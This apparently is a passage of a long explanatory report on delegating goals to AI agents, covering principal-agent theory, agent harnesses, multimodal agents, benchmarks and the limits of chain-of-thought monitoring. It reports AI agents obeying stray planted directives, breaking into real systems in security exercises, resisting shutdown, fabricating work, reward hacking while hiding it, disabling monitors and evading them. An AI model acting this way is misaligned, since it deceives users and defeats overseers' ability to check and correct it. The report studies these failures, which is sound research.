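# Delegating to AI agents whose beliefs and aims the user cannot see

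## What is delegation to an AI agent, and what can the user not see?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by observing, deciding and acting through tools, a computer or a body. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of text-producing system behind chatbots. Software teams now use agents to fix bugs, and law firms use them for due diligence, the checking of a company's papers before a deal. The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal, which in ordinary use is the user. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a black box in which the principal supplies an objective and receives an output but sees none of the reasoning or choices in between. Many products show a little more than this, because they display the agent's actions as it works, but its beliefs and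 aims are much harder to see.

### Using a tool and delegating

A person who searches a website for flights, compares fares and types in a card number is using the site as a tool, because the person makes every choice and the site carries it out. A person who calls a travel agent and asks to be in Lisbon by Friday for under 400 euros has delegated. The travel agent picks the airline, the time and the connection, and spends the client's money without calling back about each choice. A chatbot that translates a paragraph on request is also a tool. But a user who gives the Lisbon request to an AI agent with a browser and a saved card has delegated, because the AI agent now makes the choices the travel agent would have made.

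Delegation means handing over a task together with the authority to make choices in carrying it out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) emphasizes this authority. It argues that delegation also assigns responsibility, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome, and so involves more than dividing a job into parts and handing them out. A request may prescribe nearly every step or leave the agent free to set its own sub-goals. Tasks also vary in how easily anyone can verify or reverse the result.

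An agent's authorization scope is the set of actions that the principal has allowed, either explicitly or by clear implication. Much of this scope is implied. The Lisbon traveller never said whether the agent may cancel another reservation to free up money, and would be very surprised to have to.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself cannot open a file or buy a ticket. It needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines a harness more strictly, with four conditions: a loop that interleaves reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; a way to manage what enters and leaves the model's working memory; and controls such as limits and checks.

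*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine, handles a request. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and finally the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a final message, which ends the loop and returns control to the user.

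A model often writes out its working before it answers or acts, and this text is called its chain of thought. OpenAI's server sends it to Codex as a summary and an encrypted block, so the user does not get the full text. Even the full text would be an imperfect guide to the computation behind it. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main product is often the code it changed on the user's disk, and that its closing message only comments on that code. A user who reads the message without opening the files has checked very little.

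### Hidden action and hidden information

Long before AI agents existed, economists called this position a principal–agent problem. One party acts for another, their interests differ at least in part, and the party who acts knows more. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) divided such problems into hidden action and hidden information.

Hidden action arises when the principal cannot observe what the agent did. A patient cannot check whether a physician was as diligent as possible, and shareholders cannot follow managers' decisions in detail. The outcome does not show how careful the agent was, because it also depends on luck. Hidden information arises when the agent knows something that the principal does not and acts on it. Arrow's examples include factory managers in a planned economy, who know what the plant could produce and have reason not to reveal it, and insurance customers,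 who know better than the insurer how risky they are. An AI agent's aims are also hidden information, as is what it knows about its task. Arrow noted that in cases of hidden information, the principal may observe the action and still not know whether it was the most appropriate one.

The standard solution to hidden action is to pay for results. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates this with a gold mine whose owner cannot see whether the miner works hard. A rich find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a rich find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, the miner shirks and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. Paying a $100 bonus for a rich find and nothing for a poor one gives the miner enough reason to work hard, and raises the owner's expected profit to about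 $1,433.

Sreenivas and Larson carry the idea over to AI services. Their agent is in effect a seller, who runs language models at a cost and makes two choices out of the buyer's sight: which model to run, and how many tokens to spend on the job. (Tokens are the fragments of text in which models read and write, and by which sellers usually bill.) Payment per token rewards padding, and a seller can also save money by quietly running a weaker model. Suppose instead that the seller receives a share α of the value of the result. Quality rises with the number of tokens x but levels off, following

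q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the best that the model can do and k is the speed at which it gets there. If each token costs c, the seller maximises αq(x) − cx and stops at x = (1/k) ln(α/τ), where τ = c/(Mk) is the share below which no work pays at all. The quality delivered is then M(1 − τ/α). The buyer keeps a fraction 1 − α of that, and does best by offering α = √τ. If τ is 0.04, for instance, the buyer should offer a fifth of the value and will get 80% of the quality that the model could reach, whereas a seller who kept the whole value would have gone on to 96%. With two models to choose from, there can also be a threshold share at which the seller switches from the cheap one to the better one. The buyer notices the switch only as a jump in quality.

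All this assumes that the buyer can judge the result and that the agent responds to pay. A firm that sells AI services does respond to pay, but the model itself isn't paid. If the model doesn't do what the user wants, the cause is its training or its instructions, and offering it a bonus cannot change either.

The user of an AI agent has one advantage over Arrow's patient. Every tool request passes through the harness, which can log each command, edit and payment, so anyone who reads the log can find out nearly everything the agent did. There can be gaps, since a log may show that the agent ran a script without listing everything the script changed. Logs can therefore largely solve the problem of hidden action, but not the problem of hidden information. Suppose the log shows a booking for a 6 a.m. flight with two connections. The user cannot tell from that entry whether the agent overlooked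 the direct flight, believed it was full, or was seeking the lowest price when the traveller would gladly have paid more to leave later.

Rauba and colleagues trace the information gap between a principal and a language-model agent to three sources. The agent has read material that the principal has not. Nobody can easily work out what computation the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, carry out. And the principal sees only part of the agent's reasoning text, or none of it. Logging helps the principal see what the agent read, since the harness supplied it, but doesn't make the parameters easier to understand. Aradhyamath (2026), in *Opacity, Sycophancy, and the AI Governance Gap*, goes further, arguing that principal–agent theory treats missing information as a gap that contracts can narrow, but that in a neural network the gap is structural and monitoring contracts become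 unworkable. That seems right about an agent's beliefs and aims but too sweeping about its actions.

### Why instructions are always incomplete

Arrow gave reasons to doubt that, even between people, a principal who cannot see an agent's aims can solve the problem by writing instructions so thorough that they leave nothing to the agent's discretion. It takes work to write a contract that covers many contingencies, to understand it, and to establish which term applies in a given case, so real contracts stay simple. He also observed that superiors judge executives on criteria that nobody could have stated beforehand. Nearly all contracts leave some circumstances uncovered, and economists call such contracts incomplete.

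Human contracts still work because law and custom supply the terms that the parties left out. A travel agent who cancelled a client's return flight to bring the trip under 400 euros could hardly defend this by saying that the client had never forbidden it.

The theory applies to AI with little change. An instruction to an AI agent is an incomplete contract, and so is the reward that a developer uses to train one. But the travel agent grew up with the customs that fill the gaps and has a reputation to lose, while an AI agent has only what its training and the material in front of it provide. Longer instructions leave fewer gaps but don't remove them all. The harder problem is to build systems that can use context to fill in what an agreement leaves out, as people do.

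Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, tested how well agents fill such gaps. They started with 89 command-line tasks for agents and removed something the agent needed to know from the instructions. They then put the missing information where the agent would find it while working, such as in a comment in a program file, next to an unrelated directive, such as one to create a marker file. A good agent would use the information and ignore the directive.

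Among the ten models in the test, GPT-5.5 made the best use of the missing information. It completed 85% of the tasks in which it found the information, counting only tasks it could also solve with full instructions. But it ignored the irrelevant directive only 27% of the time when it saw it. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 77% of such tasks and ignored the directive 94% of the time. The most common fault across the models was to finish the user's job and also follow the directive, so a user who checked only the requested result would have noticed nothing wrong. Making agents ignore every instruction they come across does not solve the problem. Mavali and colleagues tried six defences against stray directives, and these tended to suppress the information the agent needed along with the distraction.

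### Belief, aim and opacity

In this report, an agent's belief is what its internal state represents as true, in the sense that it guides what the agent does. A booking agent believes that a flight is full if it passes over the flight because something in its internal state marks it as full. An agent's aim is the outcome its behaviour steers towards, which may differ from the instruction it received. Both definitions concern what the agent's internal states do and imply nothing about consciousness.

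Misalignment is a mismatch between the aims an agent acts on and what its user wants. Opacity is the user's inability to find out what an agent believes and aims at, as distinct from what it did. Either can occur without the other, because an opaque agent may be serving its user perfectly, and a user may see that an agent has the wrong aims.

In research on teams of people and software agents, which began well before language models, a good team-mate had to do more than produce good results. It had to be observable, so that others could learn its status, knowledge and intentions; predictable, so that they could rely on it when planning their own actions; and directable, so that they could steer it. Today's agents show their status fairly well through logs and progress messages, and they are fairly easy to direct because the user can usually interrupt them. But they are not fully observable,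 because the user cannot see what they know and intend.

### Three failures that look alike

When a delegated task goes wrong, the agent may have lacked the ability, misread the instruction, or pursued a different aim. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) contains everyday examples of the first two, more innocent causes. In one, a user asks an agent to request $30 from somebody, and the agent chooses the tool that transfers money out of the user's account. The simplest explanation is that it cannot use its tools properly. In another, the agent misreads an instruction about pending requests as permission to pay the user's overdue tickets, when it should have listed them and asked.

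An AI system has no wages to earn or rent to pay, so a difference between its aims and the user's needs more explaining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways this difference can arise. In goal misspecification, a developer or user gives the system a goal that only roughly matches the intended one. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers more correct. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

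Researchers disagree about how often deployed agents have such aims. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they grant that models have behaved as if they had one in controlled experiments. Rauba and colleagues take similar experiments as evidence that training itself can produce conflicting aims, and they base their case for the economic approach on that evidence.

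This is hard to settle partly because the same action can have quite different causes. For example, an agent told to fix a storage overflow might delete the company's live database. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) classes this as misuse of a capability if the agent was still trying to free up space, and as drift from the task if destroying data had become its objective, though the command is identical in both cases. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that collected reports of AI systems apparently working against their users, had the same problem with agents that deleted files without being asked. Its scoring favoured the mundane explanation in doubtful cases, and it acknowledges that the line between following instructions badly and pursuing other goals is blurred. It also expects the line to shift as models improve, because incompetence becomes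 a less plausible explanation.

The distinction affects what the user should do next. If the agent lacks the ability, the failure calls for an easier task or a better model. If it misread the instruction, it needs a clearer one. If it has a different aim, a clearer instruction may change nothing, since the agent can understand the instruction and still not follow it.

The coin experiment suggests that we can tell these cases apart by changing the circumstances and watching what the agent does. An agent that sought coins and one that sought a particular spot would have behaved alike as long as the coin stayed in the same place. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* used a similar method on a model that had resisted shutdown in a test. The model stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task.

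In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessed several incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. One model had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed, almost without question, that the exercise covered it. When investigators reran parts of that episode with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Another model had written repeatedly that it was inside a simulation. When investigators reran its episode with clearer evidence that it was acting in the real world, it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. What it wrote about a simulation therefore had little effect on its behaviour, which counts against calling it a belief on a functional definition. Anthropic had at first attributed the break-ins to the models' honest mistakes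 about their surroundings, but later regretted making such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

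## How do models that see, hear and act let people hand over whole goals?

A text-only language model can take on a whole goal only if everything it needs to know is already text and everything it needs to do can be done with commands. Office work rarely meets those conditions. For example, the amount to claim is on a photographed receipt, the booking site has to be used with a mouse, and the hotel answers questions only by telephone. A multimodal model is one model that takes in or produces several kinds of data, such as text, images, sound and actions. With one, the agent loop works as before, except that the harness can send the model a picture of the screen and carry out the click the model chooses.

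### One sequence for words, pictures and sound

A language model replaces each token of text with a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and does all its computation on these vectors. For the model to take in a picture, developers have to turn the picture into vectors that the model can use in the same way. Mokaria, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks*, distinguish two ways of doing this, late fusion and early fusion.

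Late fusion adds an image-processing part to an existing language model. Suppose the picture is a screenshot of a flight-search page. The software cuts it into small square patches, and an encoder, a network that has already learned to recognise images, produces a vector for each patch. These vectors don't yet fit the language model, so a further layer converts them. If vᵢ is the encoder's vector for patch i, the simplest conversion is

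zᵢ = Wvᵢ + b,

where W and b are numbers that the developers adjust in training until the language model can make use of the result. Each zᵢ has the same length as the vector for a word. The model then receives one sequence, with the vectors for the screenshot followed by the vectors for the user's request. Sound works similarly, with short slices of a recording in place of patches.

Inside the model, a mechanism called attention lets each position in the sequence draw on others. For position i, the model gives position j the weight

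aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d),

where q and k are vectors that the model computes from the content at each position, and d is their length. The model then combines information from the positions in proportion to these weights. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a position came from a word or from a patch. The word "cheapest" in the request can therefore draw directly on the patches that show the prices.

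In early fusion, developers train one network on sequences that mix words with pieces of images and sound, instead of using a separately trained encoder. Chameleon, a model from Meta's research laboratory, converts images into tokens and processes them in the same stream as text. Mokaria and colleagues describe late fusion as lighter and faster to run, and early fusion as better at fine detail, such as a speaker's tone.

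Earlier systems were pipelines of separate models. A text-only model coordinated the others and called an image-captioning program when a task involved an image. The caption might mention a table of flights and a "Continue" button but omit that the button was greyed out. The coordinator couldn't recover that detail by reasoning, because it received only the caption. Mokaria and colleagues find that systems which fuse different kinds of data generally outperform those that first translate everything into language. Converting speech to text loses less information than converting images or video, because a transcript keeps most of the content.

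Pipelines did have an advantage for supervisors. Xu (2026) points out in *AI Agent Systems* that people can inspect the intermediate results, such as the text extracted from a scanned form, before the agent acts on them. A model that works directly on image vectors need not produce such text. It can describe the screen on request, but that description may not match what guided its action.

### From tokens to clicks, speech and movement

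A multimodal model can produce actions much as it produces text. On a computer, it might output an instruction to click a certain point or type a certain word. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for agents that operate computers, uses a typical setup. The harness sends the model a screenshot. Claude models reply through a built-in computer-use tool, while other models write short lines of Python that move the mouse or press keys. The harness carries out the action, waits three seconds and takes another screenshot.

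The model has to choose the right action and also perform it in the right place on the screen. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of a smartphone agent that could identify the correct button and still fail because it pressed slightly off target. Newer models make fewer such errors. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the new model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measures how accurately a model can locate items on the screens of professional software.

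The most advanced voice agents are full-duplex, meaning they listen and speak at the same time. A caller can interrupt one mid-sentence, as they would a person.

Robots run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Guruprasad, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models*, discuss two well-known designs. OpenVLA divides movements into small discrete units and treats each unit as a token, so the model produces an arm movement as it would a phrase. The other model, π0, produces continuous movements by a method known as flow matching. It starts with random numbers in place of the movement, a, and repeatedly adjusts them:

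a ← a + δ·v(a, o).

Here o is the robot's current observation and instruction, v is a direction of adjustment the network has learned to compute, and δ is the step size. After several steps, the random numbers become a movement that suits the scene. π0 learned from about 10,000 hours of robots handling objects, covering 68 tasks and seven kinds of robot.

Recordings of robots are scarce compared with text, so developers also use other data to train models to act. In *Magma*, Yang, Tan and colleagues marked the clickable items in screenshots and traced how hands and objects moved in ordinary instructional videos. They trained a model to choose among the marks and predict the traces, using about 20 million samples in total. The model could then navigate software and control a robot arm. In simulated environments, it did almost twice as well as OpenVLA with the same amount of robot data.

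### Why this raises the level of delegation

An agent that works through the screen can use software made for people. Otherwise, a developer has to connect the agent to each program separately, and many older programs offer no way to do this. One task in *OSWorld 2.0* requires the agent to claim travel expenses by filling in a form on an old-fashioned company portal, as a person would. Agents do not always choose the screen when they have an alternative. In these tests, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the visible interface.

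In the same expenses task, the user only asks the agent to submit the claim, and the agent has to find the information it needs. It must learn the company's rules from a guide that is already open, match receipts in the email account to charges at the bank, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email can arrive partway through and change what the agent should claim. At one point the evidence is inconsistent, and the agent should ask the user before it submits anything. In a text-only chat, the user would have had to collect nearly all of this and paste it in. But the user would also have chosen what to include, while an agent that finds its own context may pick up stray instructions too, as in the experiment by Mavali and colleagues.

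Agents can also check their work by looking at it. An agent that has filled in a date can look at the confirmation page to see whether the site accepted the right one. It can then return a finished job instead of a draft for the user to test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), describes a more elaborate version that evaluators used on freelance projects. One agent did the work, and a second played a demanding client, who opened the files, took screenshots, compared them with the brief and sent the work back if it found faults. The evaluators credited this loop with making the work better as spending increased.

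An agent that can see its work may still not check it carefully. In *OSWorld 2.0*, agents devoted only about a tenth of their activity to verification and less than 7% to detecting and repairing their own mistakes. In one of the freelance projects, GPT-5.5 submitted a fabricated picture of a 3D model, and only someone who opened the model itself and examined its shape could detect the fraud. AI judges had trouble with this kind of inspection, and they overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate on the projects by a factor of nearly three.

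### How much of the work agents can do

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on *OSWorld 2.0* at roughly 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The times come from simulations. The full benchmark has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for tasks in the original OSWorld.

Astra's 72.6% is a partial score on the subset of tasks that work without internet access, so it does not show how many tasks Astra finished. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent earns credit for those it satisfies even if the finished job is unusable. For example, an expense claim with every field right except the amount would score well. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. Agents also succeeded less often on longer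 tasks. In the published comparison of models by task length, no model finished a task that would take a person more than 163 minutes. The agents could usually operate the software, but they tended to lose track of a constraint, miss a message that arrived midway, or guess where they should have asked.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) sets a stricter standard. It tests agents on 240 projects from real freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it, with no partial credit. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, according to 新智元, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had reached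 8.3%.

That is a very fast rise, though better models are not the only cause. The July round also introduced the loop with the demanding client and allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, three times the limit for the other models. The best agent in that round still could not complete more than four fifths of the projects. Later models also fall well short on other tests of office work. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports scores of 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Fable 5.2 on a test of business automation. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

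Voice agents lag behind agents that work in text. The clearest comparison is *τ-Voice* (March 2026), which tested both on the same tasks. A text agent running on GPT-5 completed 85% of them. Voice agents completed 31–51% with clean audio, and 26–38% with background noise and varied accents. Most failures came from the agent's behaviour rather than from faults in the simulated caller. One likely reason for the gap is that a voice agent has to answer before the caller hangs up, while a computer-use agent can think for a minute before it clicks.

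*DuplexWorld* (August 2026) describes voice agents as far more capable than those in earlier benchmarks, and researchers have moved on to harder tests. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested 13 voice agents in conversations with several people at once. In one scenario, a family is driving to the airport, where a parent needs to arrive by ten, and a child interrupts to ask for a stop at a park. The agent has to work out who said what, check whether the detour leaves enough time, and get the parent's approval.

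A session counts as a success only if the agent handles every person's request correctly, keeps everyone's private information private and leaves any connected systems in the right state. The best result was 65.4% on tasks with tools and 62.2% on tasks without them. Models with public parameters scored below 20%. Under this kind of standard, an agent that met each of five independent requirements 92% of the time would pass only about 66% of sessions (0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66), so these figures are not directly comparable with Astra's partial score. The capable agents were less successful with larger groups, and some agents reached the right result through an action that nobody with the authority had requested. The connected tools could not catch this because they depended on the agent to identify who was asking.

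Robots' performance is harder to sum up in a single number. For real robot data, Guruprasad and colleagues measured how far a model's predicted movements were from recorded ones, which does not tell us whether the robot would have finished the job. They also found that GPT-5, π0 and Magma all did substantially worse outside the conditions they had trained on. π0 had lost the ability to produce language after its training on movement, and Magma sometimes produced the wrong kind of output for the task. Those models are now old, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports substantial progress on robotics evaluations with those two newer models. But a robot's view still changes whenever somebody moves its camera, a problem that computer-use agents mostly avoid because a web page looks much the same on any computer. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based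 Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), general-purpose robot models are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and to the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background. For now, users can hand over a much wider range of goals to computer-use agents than to robots.

### Counting the choices in a business trip

Suppose a client in Lisbon emails a consultant to propose a workshop on Thursday or Friday. The consultant's calendar has appointments on both days, flights and hotels are listed online, and the hotel near the client takes late-arrival requests only by phone. The consultant could direct an agent through each step, telling it to open the email, accept Friday, move the three o'clock call and buy a particular ticket with the company card, or could just write, "Sort out my trip to the Lisbon workshop."

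| Part of the job | Choices the user makes when instructing each step | Further choices when the agent has only the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Which message has the current details; which day to accept; what to tell the client | Which other messages to open |
| Calendar | Which appointment to move; whether to travel the evening before | Whether an entry marked "hold" is a firm commitment |
| Browser | Which flight; which fare conditions; which hotel; which card | Whether to pay before the client confirms the day |
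| Telephone | What to ask the hotel; which alternative to accept if it refuses | How much to tell the hotel about the traveller |
| Whole trip | Whether to go | When to ask the user; when the job is finished |

A user who instructs each step of the trip makes twelve choices, while a user who gives only the goal makes one, whether to go. The agent then makes the other eleven, plus the six in the last column, for a total of seventeen. Dividing the trip differently might change the total, but the agent would still have more to decide than the user gave up, because step-by-step instructions settle some matters without anyone noticing. For example, a user who names the message to open has already decided that the agent need not search the rest of the inbox.

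Some of these choices depend on what the agent sees or hears. The calendar might show tentative appointments in a paler colour, which a text copy could easily lose. On the telephone, the clerk might say that reception closes at eleven, ten minutes before the flight lands, and offer a room in a hotel across town for 40 euros more. If the same offer appeared in a browser, the agent could leave the page open and send the consultant a question. With the clerk waiting, it has a few seconds to accept, refuse or promise to call back. The telephone call therefore leaves the least time to check with the consultant, and it relies on voice agents, which have lagged behind text agents.

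The agent can return some of the seventeen choices to the user as questions. OpenAI says that Astra uses context to fill routine gaps and asks when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, it goes ahead on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. This would improve on the guessing in *OSWorld 2.0*. But the agent still has to judge which decisions are consequential. It might treat a non-refundable fare as a routine saving, when the consultant, who half expects the client to cancel, would have paid extra for a changeable ticket.

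## Why can a user not simply read an agent's beliefs and aims?

Suppose the agent booked the 6 a.m. flight with two connections because it misread a label on the booking page and thought the direct flight was full. That mistaken belief is somewhere in the model's computation. A user might look for it in the model's internal numbers, its chain of thought, the summary of that chain that many products display, or the agent's final report. The final report is the easiest of these to read but the least likely to contain the belief.

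### From internal numbers to a closing report

A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a sequence. They determine what the model does next, so any belief that guides the agent is in them. But people can't read them directly, because training adjusts the model until its outputs are right without anyone assigning a meaning to any particular number. A single fact can be spread across thousands of numbers, each of which may also help represent many other facts. Researchers have tools that partly translate activations, but someone who uses a model through a company's servers never receives the activations.

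The chain of thought is at least in words. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) adopts the explanation that these words tend to be informative because a language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote. A word in its chain of thought should therefore have roughly the meaning a reader would give it.

An agent's text leaves out a good deal of what is in its activations. For example, a model might hold 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each at a given layer and position, or 128,000 bits in total. If it then writes one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, that token can carry at most log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits. The text therefore can't be a full record of the activations, though the ratio doesn't measure how many beliefs are missing, because much of the internal capacity may be idle or irrelevant to the decision.

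How much a model can work out without writing anything depends on its design. Opaque serial depth is roughly the length of the longest path through the computation that does not pass through something readable, such as a written token. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, this depth is proportional to the number of layers. Attention lets a later position use an earlier position's hidden vectors, but each such step also moves up a layer, and the path ends at the top layer. A plan with hundreds of dependent steps therefore has to pass through written tokens somewhere, but the model can make a short inference, such as "that flight is full, so skip it", without writing it down.

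Even when an agent's written reasoning states a belief, the user has to find it. *When the Chain Breaks*, a 2026 study of how people diagnose errors in models' written reasoning, found that readers described long chains as repetitive and badly organised. They had trouble connecting conclusions to premises when the model corrected itself or branched off, and some checked individual steps with a web search. The reasoning can also be invalid when the answer is correct. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), an experiment with grade-school mathematics, this happened often, and more so on harder problems, although the set-up gave the models no reason to hide anything.

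Summaries of a model's reasoning are shorter and more orderly than the reasoning itself. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the hidden reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the summaries. In nine of 18 solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 to competition mathematics problems, the hidden reasoning stated the answer before deriving it. One summary covered only the formatting of the answer, not the mathematics. A model that states the answer first may have recalled it or worked it out within its activations. In either case, the derivation that follows explains little about where the answer came from. The sample is small, and a booking agent might state its answer first less often, since competition answers are something a model can memorise.

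The agent writes its closing report for the user. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI said it taught its model to carry useful ideas from the chain of thought into the answer. But developers also train answers to be helpful, polite and acceptable to the people who rate them. OpenAI argued that it could not train user preferences into the chain of thought in the same way, because the chain would then stop being a candid record. The user therefore sees the text that is under the most pressure to read well.

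For the Lisbon flight, the chain of thought might contain "direct flight full, look at connections". The summary might be "Comparing connections within the budget", and the report might be "I've booked your flight to Lisbon for 389 euros". Both would be accurate, but neither would show the mistake.

### What the main providers show, and why they withhold the rest

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all hide the raw chain of thought of their main hosted models from ordinary customers. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no display setting returns it. Current Claude models return an empty field by default, though a developer can request a summary written by a different model. Several of these models also write short progress notes between tool calls for the person watching the agent. The developer receives these as empty fields by default too, but can request summaries and get one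 for each note.

OpenAI likewise provides summaries only to developers who ask for them. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement, in which developers receive only the final output by default. Developers who build products on these models can pass on less to their users than they receive. All three companies charge for the hidden tokens, so an ordinary customer is in much the same position as the buyer in Sreenivas and Larson's model, who pays for work without seeing it.

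In 2024, OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding the chain of thought from users: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring it. Competitive advantage matters because a rival could train its own model on the reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* also cites safety, and Anthropic mentions preventing misuse. A chain of thought can contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer.

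The monitoring argument for hiding the chain of thought is that some users would complain about what they read, which would tempt the developer to train the model to write something nicer. Experiments suggest that this would backfire. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* recounts that when researchers penalised bad reasoning during training, models kept cheating at their tasks but wrote innocent-looking chains. This is a strong reason not to train on the chain of thought, but a weaker reason to hide it, because a company could publish the text and still refuse to train on it.

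Models with public parameters are an exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host its open models can return the full chain of thought, which OpenAI's own hosted models do not offer.

### Five conditions for reading a chain of thought

Even if a user, or a monitoring program acting for the user, got the raw text, five conditions must hold before reading it helps anyone oversee the model, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026).

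1. The model must write a chain of thought and need it for complex reasoning. This fails if the design passes internal vectors from one step to the next in place of words, because the opaque path can then grow with the length of the task. Research models already work this way, though no developer has confirmed using such a design in a leading model.
2. The text must be in language that people can read. Leading models sometimes drift into compressed, unnatural wording. When OpenAI reported in October 2026 on agents that had disabled its monitoring, it printed plain-language interpretations beside the agents' own words.
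3. The text must be faithful, meaning that it matches the computation that produced the behaviour. A model can instead settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it.
4. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour. It can read a faithful chain and still accept the model's argument that an action was permissible. Some models can also evade a monitor. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do so under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed it to try.
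5. The chain must add something to the record of actions. If a monitor catches 90% of bad behaviour with the chain and 88% from the actions alone, reading the chain gains very little.

The conditions form a sequence, so if an early one fails, the later ones are irrelevant. A user who receives only a summary cannot test whether the original was readable or faithful. Outside experts can do little more. Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish and found that all three disclose fully on the fifth condition but only partly on the other four. A few evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, have received raw chains under agreed terms.

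### Testing whether the text matches the cause

Nobody can compare a chain of thought directly with the computation behind it, so researchers rely on experiments. Some reword the chain to see whether the model relied on a code hidden in the exact wording. Others cut or corrupt the chain to see whether the answer depended on it. Researchers also plant a cue that will influence the answer and check whether the model mentions it.

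Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used the third method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models each multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it or a note in the question's metadata. They selected the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Since the hint was the only change, it very probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

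The same researchers also trained models in environments where a flaw let the models collect the reward without doing the task. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six environments, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Those models are now old, and a hint is a hard case for this kind of reading because the model can take the hinted answer without reasoning, and so need not write about it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark in which monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps towards it. Other researchers have found that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks they can do only by writing out their working. An agent's text is therefore more likely to reveal a long plan than its reason for choosing between two similar flights.

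Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured something closer to what a user needs. They asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decisions in related cases. If the observer is right in a share a₀ of cases without the explanation and a₁ with it, the normalised gain is

G = (a₁ − a₀)/(1 − a₀).

Across 18 models, the gain was between 11% and 37%. A gain of 20% would raise an observer's accuracy from 70% to 76%. The models' own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models, which suggests that a model has some access to its own reasons. But 5–15% of the explanations were badly misleading, and a user cannot identify those just by reading them.

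### Why training an agent to report its beliefs may fail

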